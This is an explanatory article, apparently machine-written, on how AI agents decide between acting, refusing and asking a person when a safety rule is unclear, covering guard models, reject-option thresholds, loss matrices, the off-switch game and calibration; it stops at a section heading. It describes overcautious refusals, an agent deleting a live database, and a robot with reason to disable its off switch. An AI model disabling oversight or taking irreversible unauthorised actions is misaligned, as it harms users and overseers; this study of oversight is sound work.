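# How AI agents should act when a safety rule is unclear: refusing, asking a person, and the cost of delay

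## What makes a safety rule unclear, and what can an agent do about it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, sending a message or moving a robot's arm, and carries them out with little supervision. Developers and users give agents safety rules, which forbid some actions and require permission for others. People write these rules in advance, usually in ordinary language, so an agent will eventually face an action that its rules don't clearly allow or forbid. It can go ahead, refuse, or ask a person and wait. A wrong guess may do permanent damage, but the agent will get little done if it stops whenever it is unsure.

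Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from an internal log of incidents, in which a user asks the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work within a software project. Developers keep some on their own machines and others on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out those whose names fit a pattern, and prepares a command to delete them all. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. It would block this command because the request is vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

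Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent works under the rule "never delete shared work unless the user has authorised it". The agent can't tell whether the request authorises it to delete branches on the server. A safety rule like this is an imprecise specification, meaning that what the agent knows is not enough to settle whether the rule permits an action. The same rule can therefore be precise one day and imprecise the next. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) similarly defines a request as underspecified when its wording and context together do not determine the intended actions, so the same words may be clear in another setting. If the user and the agent had just gone through a list of six abandoned branches on the server, the request would need no explanation.

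### Where the doubt comes from

Some of the doubt comes from the wording. "Old" could mean untouched for a month or already merged into the main version of the project, and "clean up" could mean delete or archive. The agent cannot find out which meaning the user intended by inspecting the server. Robots face the same problem. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives the example of the instruction "Put a bolt in tray 1" in a workspace that stocks three types of bolt.

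*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides such instructions further, by whether they leave open which operation the user wants, which object it applies to, or how far its effects may reach. The paper treats these separately because a system that grants permissions needs to know the action, the object and the surroundings. The distinction also affects what the agent can ask. If the object is missing, the agent can see the candidates and ask, for example, which branches the user means. It has nothing so definite to ask about when the purpose is vague. A wide reach warns of danger but doesn't identify a particular missing fact.

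Even when the wording is clear, an agent may lack facts about the situation. A user may ask it to "delete my merged branches on the server" when it does not know which branches are the user's, or whether a colleague has added work since the merge. Anthropic counts it as an honest mistake when an agent takes someone else's branch for its own. Looking more closely usually helps, although it can also reveal new problems. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes two examples of problems that the request alone would not have revealed. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up a temporary folder, and the agent finds files there marked as not to be deleted. In the other, the user gives a meeting time of 2 pm, but the calendar shows 3 pm.

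There are also cases that no rule covers. Suppose the agent moves the branches to an archive that empties itself after thirty days instead of deleting them. Whoever wrote the rule about deletion probably never thought of this. Precise language, such as code, does not solve the problem, because a program will apply a rule exactly as someone wrote it, including any oversight. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' actions against rules written as a program, concedes that a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact can still produce a wrong decision.

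Two rules can also conflict. For example, a second rule might require the agent to immediately remove any branch containing a leaked password. If one of the old branches contains one but its owner has not agreed to the deletion, the agent cannot obey both rules. A common solution is to let the narrower rule override the broader one. *VEPA* (2026) uses this approach in a prompt for a guard, which is a program or model, separate from the agent, that checks each proposed action before it runs. The prompt instructs the guard to mark every rule as one that applies, one to skip, one that a narrower rule overrides, or one whose application is uncertain, and to refuse when the case remains too ambiguous. This approach works only when one rule is narrower than the other. The password rule and the ownership rule each cover cases that the other does not, so neither obviously takes priority.

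Liu and colleagues distinguish genuine conflicts from cases where a user sets aside a default. Their example of a conflict is a traveller who wants to leave Paris on the day they travel there, which the researchers regard as impossible. A user who says "ignore the usual policy and send it anyway" has made a coherent, if unusual, request. The agent should treat this as a question of whether the user has the authority to set that policy aside.

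A limit may have an exact value that the agent doesn't know. The team might allow bulk deletions up to a certain number of branches but keep that number in a settings file the agent cannot open. The word "old" is vague in a different way, because it has no exact value until somebody picks one. For a robot, the limit may be the weight a shelf can bear, which is a physical property of the shelf rather than a person's decision.

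The last source of doubt is what the user authorised. A request can make a goal clear without granting permission for every way of reaching it. Anthropic's reviewing model treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch. Similarly, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. The user may also give clear permission without having the right to, for example when the branches belong to another team.

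### Which doubts a person can settle

A question helps only if the person asked can answer it. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe three kinds of gap and a remedy for each. When an operation lacks an input it needs, the agent should ask for that specific input. If told to "give Sarah a bonus", it should ask which Sarah, how much and why, rather than make a general request for more information. When the agent cannot confirm the state of things, it should make one limited check and, if that fails, hand the matter to a person. When it lacks authority for a high-impact step, it should say exactly what it is about to do and ask for approval of that step. They add that the operator should decide beforehand which actions need approval, because a model that infers this from the wording of a request may misjudge it or be misled by an attacker.

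These remedies work well for missing inputs, unconfirmed facts and doubtful permission, but less well for defects in the rules, because an answer about one set of branches doesn't change the rule.

| Source of doubt | What a person's answer can settle | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Which branches the user means, and whether to delete or archive them | Usually nothing, if the question lists the candidates |
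| Missing facts | Whatever that person happens to know | A look at the server's records, preferably before asking |
| A case no rule covers | This case, if the person has the power to decide it | A new rule, or the question will come back |
| Rules in conflict | Which rule to follow today | An order of priority from whoever owns the rules |
| A limit of unknown value | The figure, if somebody has set one | A measurement, if the limit is physical |
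| Doubtful authority | Whether the agent may go ahead | An answer from the owner of the branches, who may not be the user |

The user can thus settle what "old" means, but someone else may need to answer questions about a colleague's branch. An agent that takes every doubt to whoever started the task will get some answers that carry no authority and others that are guesses. It may also get a confident "yes" to a factual question it could have checked itself in a second.

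### The available responses and their costs

The agent in the example has five broad options. One is to execute the command. If that turns out to be a mistake, the severity of the damage depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse it. Ji and colleagues cite the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent reportedly working on a test copy of a company's system deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

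An agent can refuse, but a mistaken refusal leaves legitimate work undone, and a user who meets enough of them will stop using the agent or switch off its checks. Derner notes that a robot may hurt someone if it carries out an unsafe instruction and is useless if it refuses clear ones, while a needless question only takes up some of the operator's time.

The agent can hold in a safe state, where the system can stay without causing harm until someone decides what to do. This is easy for the coding agent, since leaving the branches on the server for another day harms nobody. It is harder when the agent has already done half the job. If an agent swapping one flight for another cancels the old booking before checking that the new flight has a free seat, stopping there leaves the traveller with no flight. Holding therefore goes wrong when the state was never safe or stops being safe while the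 agent waits.

The agent can also take a safer alternative. It might delete only merged branches on the user's own machine, or list candidates on the server without deleting any. A badly chosen alternative gives a partial result, or one the user did not want. If the agent does not report the substitution, the user may believe the job is finished. The agent also needs to check the alternative against the rules, as the self-emptying archive shows.

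Finally, the agent can pause the action and ask a human reviewer to decide, which is called escalation. Even a good question takes the reviewer's attention and delays the action, and the reply may be wrong. Over-asking is asking about an action the agent should simply run, such as listing the branches. Under-asking is running an action it should have asked about, such as deleting all the branches.

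An agent that does nothing has not necessarily chosen to refuse or to ask a person. Ji and colleagues distinguish an agent that asks an answerable question or openly declines from one that merely stops after producing a plan or a trial run. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an outside observer can't tell a deliberate pause from a crash unless the agent records what it was missing and what it did next.

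Operators usually decide in advance what an agent does when a rule is unclear and nobody has answered. A conservative default is a cautious action for that situation, such as refusing, holding or stopping. Security engineers have long preferred to list what a program may do and refuse everything else. Designers always overlook some cases, and with such a list an overlooked case leads to a refusal instead of an intrusion.

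### How checks fail, and how to count their errors

A guard adds further uncertainty because it may break down or fail to return a verdict. If it times out while checking a branch deletion, for example, a fail-closed guard blocks the deletion, while a fail-open guard lets it run.

A system that fails closed can still cause harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary distinguishes two kinds of failure. A *fail secure* system stays secure when it fails, though the failure may still cause damage. A *fail safe* system prevents damage to particular data, property and life, though the failure may compromise security. For example, an electronic door that stays locked in a power cut keeps burglars out, but it may trap people inside during a fire.

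A working guard makes two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, such as deleting a branch that the user named and owns. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, such as deleting a colleague's unfinished work. The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 harmless actions and 20 dangerous ones, and the guard blocks 30 of the harmless and 16 of the dangerous. Its false positive rate is 3% and its false negative rate is 20%. But 30 of the 46 blocked actions were harmless, so a user who sees only the blocks will think the guard is wrong about two times in three.

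Latency is the time between an agent proposing an action and the action either running or being refused. If the agent proposes the deletion at 10:00 and the user approves it at 10:40, the latency is about forty minutes. Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time, such as eight projects cleaned up per day. Either can get worse without much change in the other. An agent with other projects to work on may wait forty minutes for an answer and still finish nearly as much that day. But a guard that adds only two seconds to each of 1,800 consecutive actions uses up an hour of the agent's working time.

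### Why blocking and waiting are separate costs

An agent can refuse in a fraction of a second, but if the action was harmless and the task depended on it, the task is lost. An agent that asks may wait forty minutes to learn that the user meant only the branches on their own machine, but it can then do exactly what the user wanted. A single measure of "friction" would combine these two outcomes, though a user with a deadline in ten minutes would rank them differently from a user with a free afternoon.

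Blocking an action also doesn't have to end the task. In Anthropic's design, the agent is told why the action was refused and instructed to look for a safer way that doesn't evade the block, so a mistaken block typically means one more attempt. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly distinguish refusing a task from refusing to take its next step until the conditions for that step are met. In the branches example, the agent could drop the deletion on the server, tidy the user's own machine, and ask about the rest.

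That question also needs a deadline default, which is what the agent will do if no answer arrives in time. For instance, if the user has not replied by six o'clock, the agent leaves the server's branches alone and says so. Without a deadline default, an unanswered question can be as bad as a refusal and a long wait combined, because the agent has held the task open all day and the old branches are still there.

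## When is it worth asking rather than acting or refusing?

An agent should ask when asking would do less harm than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. To compare the two, somebody has to put a number on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the agent needs an estimate of how likely each one is. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for pattern-recognition systems in 1970, and researchers have since adapted it to robots and software agents.

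### The reject option

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes. For example, one might sort proposed branch deletions into permitted and forbidden. A classifier with a reject option can also leave a deletion unsorted and pass the decision to someone else.

Chow's rule determines when the classifier should decline. Let a correct label have a loss of 0, a wrong label a loss of 1, and declining a loss of c. If a deletion is permitted with probability p, the label "permitted" has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is less than c when p is above 1 − c. Similarly, the label "forbidden" has an expected loss of p, which is less than c when p is below c. The classifier should decline when p is between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which puts the thresholds at 0.2 and 0.8. The classifier doesn't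 need an exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 are both above the upper threshold and lead to the same decision.

The penalty for declining, c, also has to be low enough. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, explains that it should be no more than 0.5, because guessing at random between two classes carries an average penalty of 0.5. At c = 0.5 the two thresholds meet and the classifier never declines.

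DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply this reasoning to agents built on language models. Asking takes some of a person's labour, and a wrong action is worse. They prove that an agent with accurate probabilities minimises its expected loss by acting only when its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from an error. If an error is four times as bad as a question, the agent should be at least 75% sure before it acts. If an error is twenty times as bad, the agent should be at least 95% sure.

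These rules use one cost for every error. But deleting a colleague's unfinished work is usually worse than leaving an old branch in place, so an agent that can refuse as well as ask needs separate costs for the two mistakes. In 2010, Yao published a model of three-way decisions that allows for this. Each of the three responses (accept, defer or reject) has one cost if the item belongs to the class in question and another if it does not, which makes six costs in all. Two cuts follow from them. For an agent, they work like this:

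- Execute if p is above A / (A + B). A is how much more executing costs than asking if the action is forbidden, and B is how much more asking costs than executing if it is permitted.
- Refuse if p is below C / (C + D). C is how much more asking costs than refusing if the action is forbidden, and D is how much more refusing costs than asking if it is permitted.

The agent asks when p is between the two thresholds. This is possible only if the first threshold is higher than the second, which is true only when the burden of asking is small enough.

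### A robot's loss matrix

Derner uses three-way decisions in CATWAY, a gate that determines whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The gate sorts instructions into four types. A clear instruction is feasible and permitted, and has only one reasonable reading. An ambiguous one has several readings that would lead the robot to do different things. An infeasible one needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks. An unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from somebody without the authority to give it.

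A loss matrix lists the cost of each response under each condition. Derner chose these values to express an operator's preferences and did not measure them:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A needless question about a clear instruction carries a penalty of 1 point. A question about an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2 points, because the person may insist and the robot may then give in. The extra point is equivalent to a 1-in-20 chance of the 20-point loss.

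Suppose the robot has ruled out everything except "clear" and "unsafe", and the instruction is clear with probability p. The expected losses are:

- Execute: 20(1 − p)
- Ask: p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p
- Refuse: 4p

Executing has a lower expected loss than asking when 20(1 − p) < 2 − p, which means that p is above 18/19, or about 95%. Refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when 4p < 2 − p, which means that p is below 2/5. The robot therefore asks whenever p is between 40% and about 95%. At 90%, for example, the expected loss is 2 for executing, 3.6 for refusing and 1.1 for asking.

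The thresholds depend on what the robot thinks the instruction might be if it isn't clear. If it might be infeasible, the robot executes when the probability of "clear" is above 2/3, refuses when it is below 1/4, and asks in between, since a failed attempt carries a penalty of only 3. If it might be ambiguous, the robot executes above 5/6 and otherwise asks. It never refuses, because asking carries a smaller penalty than refusing whether or not the instruction is ambiguous.

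When all four conditions are possible, the robot executes an instruction if the probability of "clear" exceeds the sum of 5 times the probability of "ambiguous", 2 times that of "infeasible" and 18 times that of "unsafe". If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear, 5% ambiguous and 5% unsafe, the sum is 0.25 + 0.90 = 1.15. This is greater than the 0.9 probability of "clear", so the robot asks. If the remaining 10% were all ambiguous, the sum would be 0.5 and the robot would execute the instruction.

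Derner points out that a higher cost for executing unsafe instructions leads to more questions but no more refusals. If that cost rises from 20 to 100, the robot needs to be about 99% sure an instruction is safe before executing it, but it still refuses only when the probability that the instruction is safe is below 2/5. However, this assumes that the cost of asking about an unsafe instruction stays at 2. If that cost reflects a 1-in-20 chance that the robot gives in when a person insists, it should rise to 6 when the accident costs 100, and the robot should then refuse below 2/3. The operator therefore needs to know how the robot responds to a person who insists.

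### How delay changes the choice

The matrix has no separate entry for waiting, so the following worked example adds a loss d for delay whenever the agent asks, whatever the instruction turns out to be. If the agent is unsure whether the instruction is "clear" or "unsafe", the expected loss from asking becomes 2 − p + d, and the expected losses from the other two responses stay the same.

Executing has a lower expected loss than asking when 20(1 − p) < 2 − p + d, so the upper limit becomes (18 − d)/19. Refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when 4p < 2 − p + d, so the lower limit becomes (2 + d)/5. At d = 1, the robot executes when p is above 89% and refuses when p is below 60%. At d = 2, the limits are 84% and 80%, so the robot asks only in the narrow range between them.

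The limits meet when (18 − d)/19 = (2 + d)/5. Multiplying out gives 90 − 5d = 38 + 19d, so d = 13/6, and both limits are then 5/6. If the cost of delay, d, is greater than 13/6, the robot should never ask. It should execute when the probability of "clear" is above 5/6 and refuse otherwise. Comparing 20(1 − p) directly with 4p gives the same threshold.

As d rises from 0 to 13/6, the upper limit falls by about 11 percentage points and the lower limit rises by about 43. Slow answers should therefore make this robot refuse much more often and act on its own only slightly more often.

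The same steps show how long a question stays worthwhile for the other doubts:

| Alternative to "clear" | Execute above | Refuse below | Asking stops paying at | Single cut after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | (2 − d)/3 | (1 + d)/4 | d = 5/7 | 3/7 |
| Unsafe | (18 − d)/19 | (2 + d)/5 | d = 13/6 | 5/6 |
| Ambiguous | (5 − d)/6 | Never, while d is below 3 | d = 3 | 1/3 |

If half an hour of waiting counts as a loss of one unit, it is worth waiting up to 21 minutes for an answer to a question about feasibility, 65 minutes for one about safety, and 90 minutes for one about meaning. An operator could set a different time limit for each kind of question.

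This example applies a penalty for delay even when the instruction is unsafe and nobody loses anything by waiting. If the penalty applies only when the instruction was clear, asking about safety remains worthwhile until d = 2.6. The single cut is still 5/6, because it depends only on the penalties for executing and refusing.

### What an answer is worth

An agent can also decide whether to ask by estimating how much the answer would improve the expected outcome. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, and refusing is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. A perfect reviewer would approve the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 before accounting for delay. That is 6 more than acting without asking, the better of the other two options, so the agent should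 ask if the delay would reduce that value by less than 6.

The 6 is the expected harm that the reviewer prevents, 0.2 × 30. If acting had looked worse than refusing, the answer would be worth the expected gain lost by refusing. In general, a perfect reviewer's answer is worth the smaller of these two amounts, so it is worth most when acting and refusing look equally good. In this example, that happens when the action has a 75% chance of being good, and an answer is then worth 7.5. If the chance is 99%, an answer is worth only 0.3, even though a mistake would still cause a harm of 30.

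The example is a small case of the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyse in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot wants what the human wants but isn't sure what that is. The paper proves that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or shutting down, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. It compares this result with a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

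"The Off-Switch Game" examines why a robot would leave its off switch working. A robot that is certain of its objective and models the human as sometimes making mistakes has a reason to disable the switch. A robot that is uncertain of its objective has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a human's decision to use it is evidence about whether the robot's action is good.

Derner gives a similar condition that also accounts for mistakes the robot may make after it gets an answer. Asking is best when the cost of the question plus the expected loss from the robot's second decision is less than the expected loss from either executing or refusing now. CATWAY itself uses the fixed costs in its matrix and does not look ahead to the second decision.

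### What if the reviewer is wrong, or the costs are?

The figure of 6 holds only if the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 14e before any delay, because each mistake either blocks an action worth +10 or allows one worth −30. Once e exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, the agent would do better to act without asking. If delay reduces the value of asking by 3, that threshold falls to about 21%.

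Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also model a less extreme case, in which the human makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. The robot's belief about the action's worth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting for the human's decision is then σ²S − |μ|C, where S is how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's worth and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty favours waiting, but a robot that already expects a large gain or loss has more to lose from being overruled by mistake.

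Other researchers have questioned the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that neither the normal distribution nor this model of human error is usually realistic. It finds that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. Carey (2018) relaxed the assumption that the robot and the human have exactly the same goals. Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed that the main results hold only if asking the human has no downside, which isn't the case when an agent has to wait for the answer.

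The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and describe an agent that has a piece of code for deleting a user's files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to suit either version, and only the agent knows which. The outcomes are worth:

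| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks "shall I run it?", the user's best reply is yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The agent does better if it runs the older code without asking, since the worst outcome is −1, and asks only about the newer code, which could crash the computer. That policy raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, so asking every time is a mistake for this agent even when the user is perfectly rational.

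The result depends on the agent asking a bare yes-or-no question. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can safely leave the decision to the human. In the file example, the user would then approve exactly the two matching cases, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, twice that of the bare question. They also find that giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, can sometimes mean the agent does best by deferring less often.

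In the game, the human is also the robot's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as an important limitation, because a robot with another source might prefer to consult it first. A coding agent, for example, can check the server's records before asking a person.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to a series of decisions in which the agent can act or ask at each step. The human chooses whether to oversee, and the agent learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. The off-switch game is the special case in which the human always oversees and can only approve the action or shut the agent down.

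The size of each loss is uncertain too. Derner re-ran CATWAY's decisions with losses from 5 to 100 for executing an unsafe instruction, and the average loss on new robots stayed between 0.05 and 0.09 per instruction. Another loss matrix doubled the loss for asking about clear and infeasible instructions and raised it from 2 to 3 for unsafe ones. The average loss on household instructions then rose from 0.28 to 0.43, partly because each needless question added a larger loss.

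Errors in the probabilities can also make the calculation unreliable. Chow assumed that the system knows them exactly. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues later showed that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Suppose a robot overestimates the chance of "clear" by ten percentage points. With a threshold of 18/19, it will start executing when the true chance is about 85%. Its expected loss is then about 3, compared with about 1.15 for asking.

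### Does the rule work on real instructions?

Derner tested CATWAY with three small language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. The tests used text only and no robot moved. The gate first prompts the model ten times to choose which of the four conditions applies, and counts the answers as votes. It then prompts the model once to score ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A statistical model combines the votes and scores into four probabilities, and the loss matrix determines the response. Each decision therefore takes eleven answers from the language model.

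Derner fitted the gate on 432 labelled household instructions and then left it unchanged. The tests covered 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for an assembly robot and a delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home navigation instructions written by other researchers. There were three main comparisons. A direct prompt told the model to choose between executing, asking and refusing, and a cost-aware prompt also gave it the loss matrix. The third was an unguarded agent that simply wrote a plan for the robot. The table gives the mean loss per instruction across the six model configurations:

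| Method | Generations | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 1 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

On household instructions, CATWAY had a significantly lower cost in all 18 comparisons (three alternatives for each of six configurations). The difference was significant in only 9 of 18 comparisons for the new robots and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. On either of those sets, the difference from the cost-aware prompt was significant in only two of the six configurations. CATWAY's cost was never significantly higher than an alternative's.

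CATWAY also had an advantage over the three alternatives because it alone was fitted on labelled examples. Outside the household set, it did not differ significantly from two simpler gates fitted on the same examples. One of these acts on the most likely condition if its probability is high enough, and the other uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of plausible answers. The experiment therefore supports using a fitted gate more strongly than it supports using CATWAY in particular.

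CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any of the six configurations. It refused immediately in 849 of the 852 decisions and asked in the other three. The direct prompt led to one unsafe execution and the cost-aware prompt to five. Even the difference between five and none is not statistically significant, so these counts are too small to show that CATWAY is safer than either prompt.

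Most of CATWAY's advantage came from a lower loss on the other mistakes, and it finished less work without help. On the household test, it executed 72% of the clear instructions, while the direct prompt executed 92%. CATWAY asked questions about 29% of instructions, compared with 23% for the direct prompt. If each question also added one unit of loss for delay, the mean loss would rise by about 0.29 for CATWAY and 0.23 for the direct prompt. CATWAY would keep most of its lead, but its operator would spend more time answering questions.

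The study has other limitations. Derner defined the candidate gates and the method for choosing among them after seeing test results. An AI assistant from the same family as one of the tested models drafted the instructions for the new robots, and one person checked the labels. The robot's questions received scripted replies, so the test did not include the partial or mistaken answers that real operators give.

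### Why votes alone failed

Derner tested a simpler gate that used only the ten votes, without the scores. With two of the six configurations, it never executed a clear instruction.

On the household calibration set, the models gave the same answer all ten times in 74% to 98% of cases, depending on the configuration. Ten identical votes can still be wrong, so the gate adds a small number v to each of the four counts, which leaves some probability for the other conditions. After ten votes for "clear", that condition has a count of 10 + v and each of the others has v. Multiplying these counts by the losses in the matrix gives 28v for executing and 10 + 4v for asking, so executing has the lower expected loss only if v is below 5/12.

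The value of v therefore determines how the gate handles every unanimous "clear" vote. Derner fitted v to the household data separately for each configuration. Without reasoning, v was 0.56 for Haiku and 0.45 for Gemma, both above the limit of about 0.42, so these gates asked about every instruction that the model had unanimously called clear.

The caution was defensible on household instructions, because 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes in the test were wrong. With the new robots, all 42 such votes were right and every question was unnecessary. The vote-only gate had a mean loss of 0.27 there, compared with 0.09 for asking Gemma what to do. Chance also played a part, because the same gate would have had a mean loss of only 0.04 with the next lower value of v that the fitting procedure considered.

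The graded scores solve the problem because they vary even when the votes don't. Ten votes for "clear" with a risk score of 0.05 can lead to a different response from ten votes with a score of 0.6. When Derner removed the scores from CATWAY for Gemma without reasoning, the mean loss on the new robots rose from 0.03 to 0.25. Another version replaces the ten votes with one set of stated probabilities, so it needs two generations instead of eleven. Its mean loss was 0.33 on household instructions and 0.07 on the new robots, so it is a reasonable choice when eleven generations take too long.

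### Can an operator just tell the model the costs?

If an operator skips the gate and describes the stakes in the prompt instead, the model may not take them into account. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with exam questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100 points, and declining scored 0. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. But the models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty. Telling them to decide based on their own stated confidence made almost no difference.

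Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold themselves, declining questions for the models whenever their stated confidence fell below it. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, the average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5-mini and from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash. Both models would have scored 0 by declining every question, so the correct threshold could not fully make up for their overconfidence.

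An experiment with older models suggests that they have trouble combining several steps. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) included a condition in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so declining was always best. The models declined only 6–42% of the time. When the same choice was a plain gamble, with no exam question to solve, they declined 93–99% of the time. Asking for the answer, the model's confidence in it and the decision in three separate prompts improved scores when the penalty for mistakes was high, but slightly lowered the average score when it was low.

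Models also judge better when to ask if they reason first. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju counted an error as four times as bad as a question and measured how often models made the better choice by that standard, with and without being told the ratio. Telling Qwen3.5-9B the ratio raised its share from 62% to 64% without extended reasoning, and to 79% with it. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% when told the ratio at its lowest reasoning setting, and to 87% with more reasoning. After further training on worked calculations, Qwen chose correctly almost every time when the prompt gave the probability of being right. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

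Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes work by Zong and colleagues in which models responded much more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for errors. It also cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly. Models trained separately for each penalty did better at high penalties than a cutoff applied from outside the model. An operator whose costs rarely change might therefore prefer training, but one whose delay costs vary from hour to hour would need a new model each time they changed.

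Derner's results give more support to stating the costs in the prompt. The cost-aware prompt had a lower mean loss than the direct prompt on all three test sets, and outside the household set it was competitive with CATWAY for four of the six configurations, three of which used reasoning. An operator can try the cost-aware prompt first, since it needs only one generation, but should test it on the model that will make the decisions. If that model doesn't respond to the stated costs, ordinary code can apply the cutoffs to its probability estimates, and the operator can then change the cost assigned to a delay without retraining the model.

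## How can an agent tell that a rule does not settle the case?

To use the thresholds in the previous section, an agent needs an estimate of how likely an action is to be permitted. Developers can get one from how much a model's answers vary, from the probabilities behind a single answer, or from the model's stated confidence. Each estimate can be wrong, so developers also need to test it on cases whose right answer they know.

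### Agreement, token probabilities and stated confidence

The simplest check, which CATWAY also uses, is to ask the model the same question several times. Suppose a developer asks a model ten times what "clean up old branches" means, using a setting that lets the answers vary. A program then groups the answers by their effect. If six would delete branches on the user's machine and four would delete them on the server, the request probably doesn't settle which the user wants.

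Entropy measures this disagreement. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten identical answers give 0, an even split between two readings gives 1, and a six-to-four split gives 0.97. Grouping by effect matters because two commands can look quite different and delete the same branches, or differ by one character and delete different ones. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 method by Zhang and Choi that estimates the entropy over what a user might have meant to decide whether a clarifying question would help.

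Sampling takes several generations, and a unanimous answer can still be wrong, as it sometimes was in Derner's tests.

Token probabilities give a graded estimate from a single answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt lists the possible responses as A, B and C and requires a one-letter reply, a program can read off the probability of each letter. Chen and colleagues could not do this with the closed commercial models they tested, because the companies' interfaces did not provide these probabilities. A developer using such a model can still ask it to state a percentage.

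### Calibration

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right. About 90% of the actions it gives a 90% chance of success should succeed. A developer can check this by grouping past actions by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its success rate.

Agents tend to be poor at judging whether a rule settles the case. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and with all three, agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. The paper suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search and similar tools for gathering evidence made agents overconfident, since the information retrieved is often unreliable. An agent that looks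 something up before deciding whether to ask may therefore become more confident than the result justifies.

Overconfident scores can still rank cases in a useful order. Suppose actions with a stated confidence of 90% succeed 70% of the time. If the threshold for acting is 75%, the agent should ask about these actions even though their stated confidence is above it. A developer with enough labelled cases can replace 90% with 70% and correct other scores in the same way.

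The developer also has to have the agent predict whether the rules allow an action, rather than whether the action will succeed. An agent may be 99% sure that a command will delete the branches on the server and have no idea whether the user authorised the deletion.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

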